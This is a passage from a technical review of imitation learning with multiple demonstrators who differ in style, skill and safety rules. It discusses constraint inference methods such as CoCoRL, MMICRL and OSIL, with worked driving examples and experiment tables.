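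Their remedy is to measure how well a new demonstration fits the first operator's policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Five networks trained on the first operator's data predict an action in each new state. If their predictions vary a lot, the state is unfamiliar and any action is acceptable. In familiar states, the score is

$$M=1-\min\!\left(\frac{(\pi_{\text{base}}(s)-a)^2}{\lambda_M},\,1\right),$$

where $\lambda_M$ is a threshold, set to 0.4 for the nut task. A squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more scores zero.

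In the user studies, the guided participants first watched examples of the base operator's style and then saw a green or red signal while recording. If more than 5% of a demonstration's steps scored zero, the system rejected it and showed the participant where it had gone wrong.

| Task | Participants | Base policy | Unguided additions | Guided additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut, simulated | 16 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
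| Hammer in a drawer, simulated | 4 | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Egg onto a plate, real robot | 4 | 60% | 30% | 85% |

Adding unguided demonstrations made all three policies worse on average. The base operator tipped the egg forwards out of the pan, while one unguided participant tipped it sideways. The policy trained on both moved sideways and forwards, then failed. Removing poorly matching steps after recording hardly helped, raising success from 9.6% to 9.7% on the round nut task and from 20.8% to 22.0% on the hammer task.

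The large gain on the real robot may partly reflect practice, because the same four people recorded demonstrations first without guidance and then with it. The same applies to the hammer task. In the round-nut study, Gandhi and colleagues assigned people to the two conditions at random, and the gain was smaller. Like Mandlekar and colleagues, they studied several human experts with real differences in behaviour, but without a safety constraint.

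Getting everyone to pass the obstacle on the right would solve the averaging problem, since any average of safe positions on the right is also safe. But Gandhi and colleagues' method assumes that the first operator's style is the right one. If that driver leaves only five centimetres of spare room, the system will flag drivers who leave half a metre as incompatible. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the method also falls short when people have real preferences, such as whether to pour the milk or the cereal first.

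An earlier method, from *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020), handled demonstrators with different goals. It estimated each demonstrator's goal from recordings that included reward values, then weighted the demonstrators so that the weighted average of their goals was close to the goal of the new task. Each time it drew data, it picked one demonstrator, using the weights as probabilities.

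This approach avoids averaging actions but still averages goals. If the new goal is 0 and the demonstrators' goals are −1 and +1, each demonstrator could get half the weight even though neither shares the learner's goal. The damage is limited because the learner gradually stops using the demonstrations and relies on its own experience. The tests involved mathematical functions and a simulated supply chain, with no explicit safety constraint.

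### Policies that can represent both sides

A mixture density network can copy both drivers at the starting point, which a policy that outputs a single action per state cannot do. The network outputs several bell curves with a probability for each, picks one curve according to those probabilities, and draws an action from it. If the curves are centred on −1 and +1 metres, practically no draws hit the obstacle when the standard deviation is 0.1 metres, and about 2.3% do when it is 0.25 metres.

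The early evidence for such policies was mixed. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced their mixture output with a single action, success on the six-operator data fell, including a 58% relative drop on a task for two robot arms. But Gandhi and colleagues found that a two-curve network usually did worse than their single-action networks. On the square nut task, with the least compatible operator's data added, it succeeded 10.0% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the single-action networks.

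This could be because Mandlekar and colleagues had 300 demonstrations and a policy with memory, while Gandhi and colleagues' mixture network had 100 demonstrations and no memory. According to Gandhi and colleagues, even a policy that can represent several behaviours may follow the first operator for most of a task and then switch to the new one for a small part of it, which is the same failure as changing sides halfway to the obstacle.

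Newer robot models often generate actions by diffusion or flow matching. A diffusion policy is trained to remove noise that was added to recorded actions, so at run time it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until an action remains. Flow matching learns a continuous path from noise to actions. In the obstacle example, some starting noise values would lead to −1 and others to +1. *Beyond Noise Steering* (2026) describes how both methods have spread to large robot models that take images and instructions as input, such as $\pi_0$.

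Many of these models generate a sequence of actions at once, which also reduces switching. If a single draw covers all five steps, the car stays on one side, much as it does when one expert drives the whole trip.

However, a policy that maps random noise continuously to actions cannot pass the obstacle on both sides without sometimes heading for it. Suppose a network turns a random number $z$ from a standard bell curve into the position $\tanh(10z)$, which climbs steeply from −1 to +1 metres around $z=0$. About 4.4% of draws land within half a metre of the centre. Making the climb ten times steeper reduces this to 0.44%, but no continuous function that reaches both sides can reduce it to zero. A continuous policy without random noise has the same problem if it passes on the left from some approaches and on the right from others, because it must head for the obstacle from some approach in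 between.

These policies still need a safety check, but it intervenes much less often. With averaging, a filter has to correct every trip, and each one ends at the edge of safety. With the generative policy in this example, the filter can reject one draw in 23 and draw again, and the other trips mostly keep the experts' safety margin.

It is less clear how much representing several behaviours contributes to the success of generative policies. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) says the reasons for their success in control are still unclear. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* found few states with several distinct valid actions in standard simulated robot benchmarks, and policies that output a single action remained competitive there. A high score on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle two experts who pass an obstacle on different sides.

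### Estimating who is skilled

Some demonstrators perform the task poorly, and separating behaviours does not correct for this. The usual approach is to estimate each person's skill from the recordings and give less weight to demonstrations from less skilled people.

Beliaev and colleagues assume that everyone follows the same optimal policy $\pi^*$ and differs only in how much random noise they add. If there are $|A|$ possible actions, demonstrator $i$ behaves as

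$$\pi_i(a|s)=e_i(s)\,\pi^*(a|s)+\frac{1-e_i(s)}{|A|},$$

where $e_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's expertise in state $s$, between 0 and 1. Training finds the policy and the expertise values that make the recordings most likely.

In one example from Beliaev and colleagues, the optimal policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.14 chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Cloning this demonstrator together with a perfect one gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while their method can recover the original probabilities. It needs information from several related states, because in a single state a noisy copy of one policy can look exactly like a perfect copy of another.

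On the nut task in Mandlekar and colleagues' robomimic collection, the method averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for behavioral cloning with memory. With all six operators, the two methods tied at 78.0%. The method also ranked five groups of chess players in the correct order from their endgame moves alone, with skill estimates between 0.921 and 0.933. These tests used several humans of different skill but no explicit safety constraint.

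The noise model doesn't fit differences in style. Suppose two drivers reach a fork where they can go left, straight or right. One always goes left and the other always goes right. With equal amounts of data, treating both as perfect followers of a 50/50 policy gives an average log-likelihood of −0.69. Treating one as perfect and the other as choosing uniformly at random fits better, at −0.55. So the method would rate one of two equally competent drivers as having no expertise at that fork.

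If one driver supplied 60% of the recordings, that driver counts as the expert in the best fit, regardless of how much room either driver leaves. The resulting policy at least chooses one side consistently, but it may be the more dangerous driver's side. If both drivers supplied equal data and there are five or more possible actions, both count as experts in the best fit.

*Imitating the Imperfect* replaces random noise with a second, consistently worse policy. Each demonstrator's data mixes pairs from one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy in unknown proportions. A classifier is trained to predict which demonstrator supplied each pair, and the method converts these predictions into a score for how likely the pair is to be optimal. It then estimates each person's expertise as the share of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats the process.

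The scores separate two kinds of behaviour but don't show which is better, so a human labels a few pairs, five in the main experiments, and the method reverses all the scores if they are the wrong way round. A policy then learns by trial and error in a simulator with the score as its reward, while the method keeps refining the score.

With six demonstrators whose expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, a simulated four-legged walker earned a reward of 6,085, compared with 1,744 with the best competing method without labels and 5,660 with GAIL trained only on the optimal pairs. When expertise ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, the walker still earned 5,932. In that harder test, the first stage overestimated expertise at 0.15 to 0.25, and nearly half the pairs it labelled optimal were not optimal. Refinement reduced that share to below 2%.

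This is a large improvement over earlier methods, but the set-up was favourable. The method selects a fixed fraction of the data as its best examples, and the experiments set this fraction to the true share of optimal pairs. In the harder test, using 20% instead of the correct 10% cut the reward to 1,757. Using 5% did almost no harm, so a designer who doesn't know the true share is better off guessing low.

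The demonstrators were also synthetic and differed only in skill. Each pair came from either a fully trained program or an early version of it, and each had driven the walker separately. A person who makes mistakes mid-task reaches states that neither program would visit. The same happens when the expert is redrawn at every step. The study also had no explicit safety constraint.

### Does higher skill mean greater safety?

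Reducing the influence of random mistakes can improve safety when those mistakes cause accidents. In one of Beliaev and colleagues' simulated grid tasks, collisions carry a large penalty. When only one of ten demonstrators was competent and the rest acted almost at random, the researchers' method reduced collisions by limiting the influence of random actions. It earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioral cloning.

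Beliaev and colleagues' model can rate a driver who always passes ten centimetres from the obstacle as more expert than a cautious driver whose clearance varies, because the first driver makes no random mistakes. Task performance, such as completion time, can also mislead. Mandlekar and colleagues' weaker operators took longer to finish, but a skilled driver who slows down near pedestrians also takes longer.

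None of these studies measured skill and safety separately in the same people, so they don't show how closely the two are correlated. A designer should estimate each expert's safety cost directly, which takes a lot of data. Suppose the designer records 50 trips per driver, as many as each robomimic operator supplied, and rejects anyone with more than two collisions. A driver with a 10% collision risk per trip would still pass about 11% of the time, and one with a 2% risk would fail about 8% of the time. If collisions were ten times rarer, the same accuracy would take about 500 trips per driver. Recording how much room each driver leaves is more efficient, because every trip provides a measurement even without a collision.

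## Can the safety rule be learned from experts who follow different rules?

Measuring each driver's safety cost requires a definition of unsafe driving, which often nobody has written down. A designer can try to infer the rule from how the experts behave. In simulation, this works fairly well if all the experts follow the same rule, even when their goals differ. If they follow different rules, an algorithm can sort them into groups and infer a rule for each group, but the designer still has to choose which of those rules a new car should follow.

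### What an expert gives up

Inverse constraint learning infers constraints from reward that an expert could have had but passed up. Suppose a driver wants to reach the station quickly. The main road takes 10 minutes, a market square would take 7, a lane behind the school 8, and the coast road 14. The driver always takes the main road. A rule against driving through the square and the lane would explain this. Avoiding the coast road isn't evidence of a rule, because a driver in a hurry would avoid it anyway.

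Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a game between a policy and a constraint. Write $R(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and $C(\pi;c)$ for its expected total cost under a candidate constraint $c$. The policy solves

$$\max_\pi R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c}\,\big[C(\pi;c)-C(\pi_E;c)\big]\le 0 ,$$

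so it must cost no more than the expert $\pi_E$ under any candidate. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while costing no more than the expert under the current candidate.
2. Switch to the candidate that charges the policies trained so far the most, compared with the expert.

In the example, the policy starts by driving through the square, so the constraint penalises driving there. The policy then switches to the lane, and the constraint penalises that too. Finally, the policy takes the main road, as the driver does, and there is nothing left to penalise.

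Kim and colleagues prove that one of the candidates found this way yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. The policy's cost under the true constraint exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates and that the reward is known. The expert doesn't have to be flawless, but the policy is only as safe as the expert was.

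### Why one task leaves the rule open

Two rules that differ only on whether the car may take the coast road fit the station trips equally well, but the inferred rule tends to be the stricter one. Policies usually keep some randomness during training, so the learner occasionally tries the coast road. The driver never does, so forbidding that road helps to distinguish the learner's trips from the driver's. The resulting rule forbids everything the driver didn't do, which would stop the car from going to the beach.

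A recording of someone driving to the beach along the coast road shows that the road is allowed, even if drivers on other trips never use it. Kim and colleagues' multi-task version trains one policy per task and looks for a single constraint across all the tasks, considering only constraints that every expert satisfies. The demonstrations can come from different people, as long as they all obey the same rule and the designer knows what each was trying to do.

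Recovering the safety rule exactly would take many tasks. If the constraint can assign any cost to any state-action pair, the proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs, which is 400 on a 10-by-10 grid with four moves. The constraint must restrict every one of these experts, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. Kim and colleagues therefore consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems. They instead give a guarantee for new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. The number of tasks it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but it covers safety on average over tasks rather than on each one.

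The single-task method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with a hidden limit on its speed or position. The experts were programs trained with the true limit, and the learned constraint could only be a linear function of the speed or position. The baseline was an earlier method by Glen Chou and colleagues.

| Hidden limit | Method | Error in learned limit | Reward compared with expert | True cost compared with expert |
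|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Earlier method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Earlier method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

The earlier method may be better than these results indicate, because Kim and colleagues had to replace its search over trajectories with a search over policies. Searching over trajectories was infeasible on a task this long.

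They also repeated the test with clumsier experts by adding random noise to every action. The learned limit was no longer exact, but the policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was about as safe.

The multi-task test used a maze with ten goals. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost. A constraint learned from one goal contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest value in each cell, also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze. The experts were all programs with the same hidden constraint, so the test did not include human experts or disagreement about safety.

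### The inferred rule depends on the vehicle

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. A careful driver in that car will never be recorded at 20 m/s with a standing obstacle less than 25 metres ahead, so an algorithm will infer that such states are forbidden. But a loaded truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed, so it can obey the rule learned from the car and still crash.

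*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) makes this point in general. The algorithm infers the set of states from which failure, such as a collision, can no longer be avoided, which is larger than the set of failures itself. That set depends on the dynamics, so a learned constraint does not easily transfer to a different vehicle, though it can still be useful on the original one. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on the multi-task game to learn a control barrier function, which a safety filter can use to keep a system away from unsafe states.

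So experts can also seem to disagree when they follow the same rule. The car driver and the truck driver keep different distances, although both follow the rule "don't hit anything".

### A safe set without known goals

Recordings rarely include people's reasons for choosing a route or a speed, so assuming a known reward is a serious limitation. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid this assumption in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* with a method called CoCoRL (convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning). As shown earlier, the expected cost of a mixture of experts is an average of the experts' expected costs, so if every expert is within budget, every mixture is too.

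CoCoRL describes each expert by a few expected totals, called features. Suppose the features are the seconds per trip spent speeding and the seconds spent tailgating, and three drivers have totals of (8, 2), (2, 8) and (2, 2). CoCoRL treats a policy as safe if its totals fall within the triangle between these points. A policy with totals of (4, 4) is inside the triangle because (4, 4) is the average of the three drivers' totals.

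A policy at (6, 6) is outside the triangle. It would be acceptable if the true rule allowed 8 seconds of each, but not if the rule allowed 10 seconds of both combined. All three drivers satisfy both rules, so the recordings are not enough to determine whether the policy is acceptable. Lindner and colleagues prove that the triangle is the largest set that can be guaranteed safe from the demonstrations alone. It excludes even a policy at (1, 1), because the algorithm has no information that less tailgating is safer.

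The guarantee requires that every expert is safe, that each limit is a budget on a weighted sum of known features, and that the experts' average feature totals are known. The experts need not be good at their tasks. Estimating the averages can take many trips. With 10 features, 3 limits, 200 drivers and a discount factor of 0.9, Lindner and colleagues' formula gives about 470 trips per driver to keep any excess over a limit below a tenth of the largest possible cost, with 95% confidence.

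They also show why inferring a reward instead of a constraint can be unsafe. In some constrained problems, every optimal policy must act at random, for example by taking a risky short cut on exactly half of the trips. A problem with a reward and no constraint always has an optimal policy that never randomises, and that policy may take the short cut every time. A designer also can't always find one penalty that works for every task. Kim and colleagues avoid this second problem by rescaling the learned constraint for each task.

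The driving test used a simulated four-way junction and synthetic demonstrations with different goals and driving preferences. In one version, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, but the car had to go straight on. In another, the surrounding drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. CoCoRL stayed safe in all versions, and performed well with about 200 demonstrations. Policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the goal. Policies that copied the demonstrators perfectly did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks but performed poorly on the new task and became unsafe among aggressive drivers.

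CoCoRL's safety record is partly due to a default controller, which waited in front of the junction when the optimiser could not find a policy within the safe set. Kim and colleagues also object that a learner restricted to mixtures of earlier behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The straight-on test shows that this does not always happen. But if the new reward is a weighted sum of the features, the best point in the safe set is always a corner, so the car can only match the feature totals of one of the demonstrators.

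### Matching safe experts without a rule

If the new car will do the same task as the experts, the designer may not need to infer a rule. Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, described earlier, maximises a known task reward while keeping the policy close to the demonstrations. They tested it on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole, without letting the ball drop below a line or enter a circle. After training on 40 recorded games, their method averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for a method that inferred the constraint and 1.99 for one that ignored the demonstrations.

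The demonstrations passed the circle on both sides, and the constraint-inferring method steered between them, straight through the circle. In a further test with one demonstration on each side from every starting position, the paper's own method had 0.025 violations per game with two constraints and 1.71 with nine.

These tests started from the same positions as the demonstrations, which favours a method that stays close to the demonstrations. Matching also produces no rule that a designer can inspect or apply to a different task. Because it copies the whole pool of experts, the designer can't choose between them either.

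### Three drivers, three gaps

All the methods so far assume that everyone shares one rule. Suppose instead that three drivers in slow traffic keep gaps of at least 2, 3 and 5 metres. The table shows how each gap would work as a rule for a new car that starts braking half a second after the car in front and brakes equally hard. The last column also assumes that all cars are 4.5 metres long and follow the same rule.

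| Minimum gap | Drivers who already comply | Highest speed without a rear-end collision | Cars per hour in one lane at 18 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3 of 3 | 14 km/h | 2,770 |
| 3 m | 2 of 3 | 22 km/h | 2,400 |
| 5 m | 1 of 3 | 36 km/h | 1,890 |

The experts' most permissive rule, 2 metres, is the strictest one that fits all the recordings. A method that looks for a constraint satisfied by every expert will therefore end up at 2 metres or less. CoCoRL has the same tendency, because each added driver can enlarge its safe set but never shrink it. If 2 metres is unsafe, one of the experts is unsafe and the guarantee no longer holds.

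The most cautious rule, 5 metres, protects the car at higher speeds, but two of the three drivers violate it, and it cuts the lane's capacity by almost a third. Applying the strictest version of every limit can also produce a set of limits that can't all be met, as discussed earlier.

Each rule depends on a single extreme driver, and collecting more data makes this worse. If one driver in a hundred follows at less than a metre, a sample of 100 drivers has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. One such driver is enough to bring the permissive rule below a metre. Similarly, one unusually nervous driver can set the cautious rule for everyone.

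The remaining option is to infer a separate rule for each type of driver. This describes the drivers better than any single rule, but it requires first grouping the recordings by driver type.

### Sorting experts by type

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, do the sorting automatically with an algorithm called MMICRL. The recordings have no labels, but the designer specifies the number of types and the task reward. The algorithm keeps one policy and one constraint for each type and repeats five steps:

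1. Let each type's current policy act in the simulator.
2. Train a density model on the results. For each type, it estimates how likely any pair of state and action is.
3. Assign each expert recording to the type under which the whole recording is most likely.
4. Update each type's constraint. This raises the estimated probability that an action is permitted if that type's experts take it, and lowers it if only the type's current policy does.
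5. Retrain each type's policy to earn reward within its constraint, with a bonus for behaving differently from the other types.

Step 3 uses whole recordings because different drivers act alike most of the time. Suppose a trip has 50 steps. On 40 of them, the 3-metre driver and the 5-metre driver would act identically. On each of the other 10, the recorded action is twice as likely for the 3-metre driver. A single step therefore favours that driver by at most 2 to 1, but the whole trip does so by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1, if the steps are treated as independent.

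The bonus in step 5 keeps the policies from merging. For each type, the algorithm finds the state-action pairs that are common for that type and rare for the others. It then rewards the policy for resembling its own type's examples and differing from the rest.

Qiao and colleagues first tested MMICRL on four 7-by-7 grid maps, three with two types of expert and one with three. The paths it learned closely resembled each type's demonstrations, while methods with a single constraint recovered only one type. The harder tests used four simulated robots. In each test, one type of robot had to avoid one end of the track, and the other type had to avoid the opposite end. The table gives the share of runs that broke the limit, for the first type and then the second.

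| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint, from a classifier | 100% / 67% | 33% / 67% | 62% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| One constraint, maximum entropy | 100% / 50% | 0% / 67% | 79% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Types sorted by single state-action pairs | 25% / 93% | 34% / 37% | 73% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| MMICRL with a simpler bonus | 33% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 34% | 52% / 50% |
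| MMICRL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 28% | 31% / 25% |

Sorting whole recordings clearly helps. MMICRL had no violations on two robots, but on the other two it still broke the limits in a quarter to just over half of the runs. Each result comes from only three training seeds. The two types of expert should also have been easy to tell apart, since one moved forwards and the other backwards. Drivers who keep a distance of 2 metres would be much harder to separate from those who keep 3 metres, especially if both spend most of the day on empty roads.

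In another test, Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of the recordings wrong labels in the first round, and MMICRL recovered. This shows that MMICRL can correct early mistakes, but it may still fail on recordings that remain ambiguous throughout training.

A small highway test is closest to the following-distance example. It used a simulator built from recorded German motorway traffic and required one type of car to keep a distance of at least 20 metres and the other at least 40. The policies learned for the first type always stayed above 20 metres, and those for the second mostly stayed above 40. Qiao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They specified both limits themselves, so the test doesn't show that the method can discover the rules that different people actually follow.

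### A rule or a preference?

A driver who keeps a 5-metre distance may have a strict personal limit, or may find that distance relaxing. MMICRL gives all types the same task reward and attributes their differences to different constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the experts have different preferences but share one set of forbidden states. Its method, MOCI, estimates how likely each recording is to come from each type and fits a set of preferences to each type. It then forbids unvisited states one at a time, each time choosing the one that makes the recordings most likely, and stops when the improvement becomes too small.

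In their test, two types of simulated expert crossed a small grid. One preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI found the water from 20 unlabelled recordings, but it also forbade some harmless cells that nobody had visited. Such errors can arise by chance. Suppose 5% of normal routes pass through a harmless cell. The chance that none of 20 recordings uses it is about 36%. If none does, forbidding the cell raises the average log-likelihood of a recording by 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold that Shah and colleagues used in one of their experiments.

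MOCI's constraint error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. However, the separate preferences seem to explain little of that gain. When Shah and colleagues allowed only one set of preferences for everyone, the error was still 0.027. Two sets gave 0.023 in the same experiment, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. MOCI also requires the number of types in advance and can't represent limits that people occasionally exceed, such as speed limits.

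We cannot check either assumption using drivers who always face the same incentives. Recording them when they have more reason to close the gap, for example when they are late, would help. A driver who prefers 5 metres should accept a smaller gap if the incentive is strong enough, while one with a strict limit should not. This is another reason to record each person on several tasks rather than many people on one task.

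*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns from people's choices between behaviours and treats those choices as an unknown mixture of several objectives, without separating task from safety. It therefore doesn't need to know the task reward, which inverse constraint learning usually requires.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) improves the inference itself. It criticises methods that score a trip by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps are permitted. MMICRL's definition of cost does this too. If each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be permitted, the whole trip scores only 37%. Such low scores can make the learned policy very conservative.

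*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that uses only safe demonstrations and needs no further trial and error in the real environment. The method learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and uses it to generate similar trips that would have earned more reward. It treats these trips as probably forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have chosen them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu report that it learns safer policies from less data than earlier methods that learn from fixed recordings.

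This reasoning fails if the designer pools data from drivers who follow different rules. An imagined trip with a 3-metre gap is quicker than the 5-metre driver's own trips, so it looks forbidden. But the 3-metre driver's recordings show the same gap as safe. The algorithm would receive opposite labels for the same behaviour, so the designer needs to group the drivers by rule before this step.

### Which rule should the car follow?

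MMICRL produces a policy for each type of expert, and the designer chooses between them. Sometimes the choice is obvious. For example, if the types turn out to be cars and trucks, a new truck should follow the trucks' rule.

The designer can start by testing each of the three drivers' rules on the new car. At 18 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react needs a gap of 2.5 metres, so the 2-metre rule is unsafe for it, however many people follow it. The rule may have been safe for the driver who used it, since someone who reacts in 0.3 seconds needs only 1.5 metres.

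This rules out 2 metres but not 3 or 5. A smaller gap gets more cars through the lane, while a larger one leaves more room to stop if the road is wet or a sensor is slow. A regulator or the designer could set a minimum gap for everyone and let passengers choose any larger one. The minimum is needed because the people in the car in front share the risk of the passenger's choice.

The minimum safety standard has to come from outside the demonstrations. Qiao and colleagues assume that no expert ever breaks their own type's rule, so their method would treat habitual tailgaters as another type of expert, whose rule allows tailgating.

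## What can be learned from unsafe demonstrations?

People can supply a safety standard from outside by marking examples of what not to do. Suppose a taxi company has recordings of 1,000 trips by competent drivers, some careful and some reckless, and nobody has noted which moments were dangerous. The company has also marked 50 trips as bad because the driver ran a red light or hit something. Researchers call recordings of such trips non-preferred demonstrations.

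In simulation, a few dozen trips marked unsafe have produced much safer policies than plain cloning on most of the tasks tested. The results depend on the other drivers being good at the task and on the marked trips covering the hazards that matter. The racing and braking experiments also used unsafe experts, but their designers wrote down the safety rule, whereas here the learner has to infer it from the marks.

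### Why neither copying nor deleting works

Cloning the whole pool copies its violations, but deleting every risky trip also removes examples of how drivers handle emergencies. Suppose the car in front brakes suddenly on 40 of the 1,000 trips, and on 30 of those the gap shrinks to less than 2 metres before the driver stops. Deleting every trip with a gap below 2 metres removes three quarters of the emergencies and keeps only the ten easiest. Deleting whole trips also discards good driving, since a ten-minute trip with three seconds of speeding is 99.5% legal.

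### Learning a cost from bad examples

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, keep all the recordings and train three networks: a cost model, a critic and a policy.

The cost model gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. Each training step compares a short clip from a non-preferred demonstration with one from the pool. If the clips' total discounted costs are $C_N$ and $C_U$, the model's probability that the non-preferred clip is the more costly one is

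$$p=\frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N}+e^{C_U}},$$

and the loss is $-\log p$. With totals of 3 and 1, $p$ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the totals the other way round, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the cost of behaviour that is more common in the marked clips, such as running red lights, and lowers the cost of behaviour that is more common in the pool. Ordinary driving is about equally common in both and does little to tell them apart.

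Some of these comparisons are wrong because the pool also contains dangerous clips. Burnwal and colleagues found that these errors did not noticeably hurt the results, probably because the marked clips are more dangerous on average. The size of the difference seems to matter, though. On a simulated walker task, the marked demonstrations had an average cost of 616 and the pool 125, and the learned costs matched the true ones well. On a simulated swimmer task, the averages were 155 and 110, and the learned costs matched the true ones only partially.

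A second loss term makes the network represent moments from the same clip similarly, so moments close together in time tend to get similar costs. Removing this term made the policies less safe on every task except the swimmer's.

The critic, $Q(s,a)$, predicts the total discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Suppose a car is 20 steps away from running a red light, which has a cost of 1. The car has not broken any rule yet, but with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the critic should predict a cost of about 0.82.

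The policy then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a|s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term is behaviour cloning on the pool. The second is the predicted future cost from starting states $s_0$ in the pool, multiplied by a penalty weight $\alpha$.

Because the reward is missing, the method uses cloning instead. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy performs almost as well as the pool's policy if the two act similarly enough in every state. The performance loss is at most $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the largest divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can change the expected reward. The bound is loose, since with $\gamma=0.99$ even a divergence of 0.0001 allows a loss of $2\epsilon$.

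Training also limits the average divergence rather than the largest. *OSIL* argues in its appendices that large differences in rarely visited states are usually acceptable because the agent is unlikely to reach them. That argument is weaker for driving, where the rare states include emergencies.

The loss has no safety budget either, so it penalises the whole predicted cost, just as the penalty in the earlier speed example kept slowing the car down after it had reached the limit. How cautious the policy becomes therefore depends on $\alpha$.

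### How the safety weight adapts

OSIL sets the weight with the rule

$$\alpha=\frac{\bar\alpha}{\text{average of }\exp\big(Q(s_0,a_0)-Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big)},$$

where $a_0$ is the action that the recorded driver took and $\bar\alpha$ is a base value that the designer chooses. With $\bar\alpha=0.01$ and a single starting state, the rule gives:

| Predicted cost of the driver's action | Predicted cost of the policy's action | $\alpha$ |
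|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.004 |

Safety gets more weight when the policy is more dangerous than the drivers, and less when it is safer.

With several starting states, the exponential can have the opposite effect. A large improvement in one state can reduce $\alpha$, the weight on safety, while the policy is still dangerous in another. Suppose the policy's predicted cost is 2 lower than the driver's in one state and 3 higher in another. Its average cost is higher than the driver's, so $\alpha$ should rise. But the average of $e^{2}$ and $e^{-3}$ is about 3.7, so $\alpha$ falls to 0.0027.

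The rule also compares the policy with the pool rather than with a safety limit, so a policy exactly as dangerous as the drivers gets $\alpha=\bar\alpha$, however dangerous they are.

Burnwal and colleagues used a base value of 0.01 for tasks with speed limits and 0.005 for navigation tasks. On the one task where they compared the two, the adaptive weight led to safer policies than a fixed one, but the result was still sensitive to the base value. To tune $\bar\alpha$, the taxi company would have to measure how dangerous the trained policies are, which it can't do without cost labels.

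### What the OSIL tests found

The tests used six simulated tasks. In three, a walker, a swimmer and an ant-like robot had to move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. In the other three, a small robot had to circle close to a boundary, visit a series of goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. Each task had 50 non-preferred demonstrations.

Burnwal and colleagues compared OSIL with plain cloning and three other methods that learn from the same two datasets. They trained every method for a million steps with five random seeds. For reference, they trained a policy with access to the true rewards and costs.

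On average across the six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best alternative. Its costs were comparable to the reference policy's, and it still earned high rewards. Plain cloning also earned high rewards but had high costs.

Giving OSIL the true costs made almost no difference on the speed tasks. It improved the results on the circling task and mainly raised the reward on the other two navigation tasks. So the learned costs were a good substitute for the true ones, at least on tasks where going too fast is the only danger.

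The circling task was also the only one on which Burnwal and colleagues varied the number of non-preferred demonstrations. Performance gradually worsened as they reduced the number from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but OSIL outperformed the alternatives at every size. Five examples may be far too few for a task with many kinds of hazard.

All the demonstrations came from DSRL, a public collection of recordings of trained simulated agents rather than human experts. This collection gave the tests demonstrations of varying safety and a true safety cost, which was hidden from the learner.

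### Giving unsafe recordings less weight

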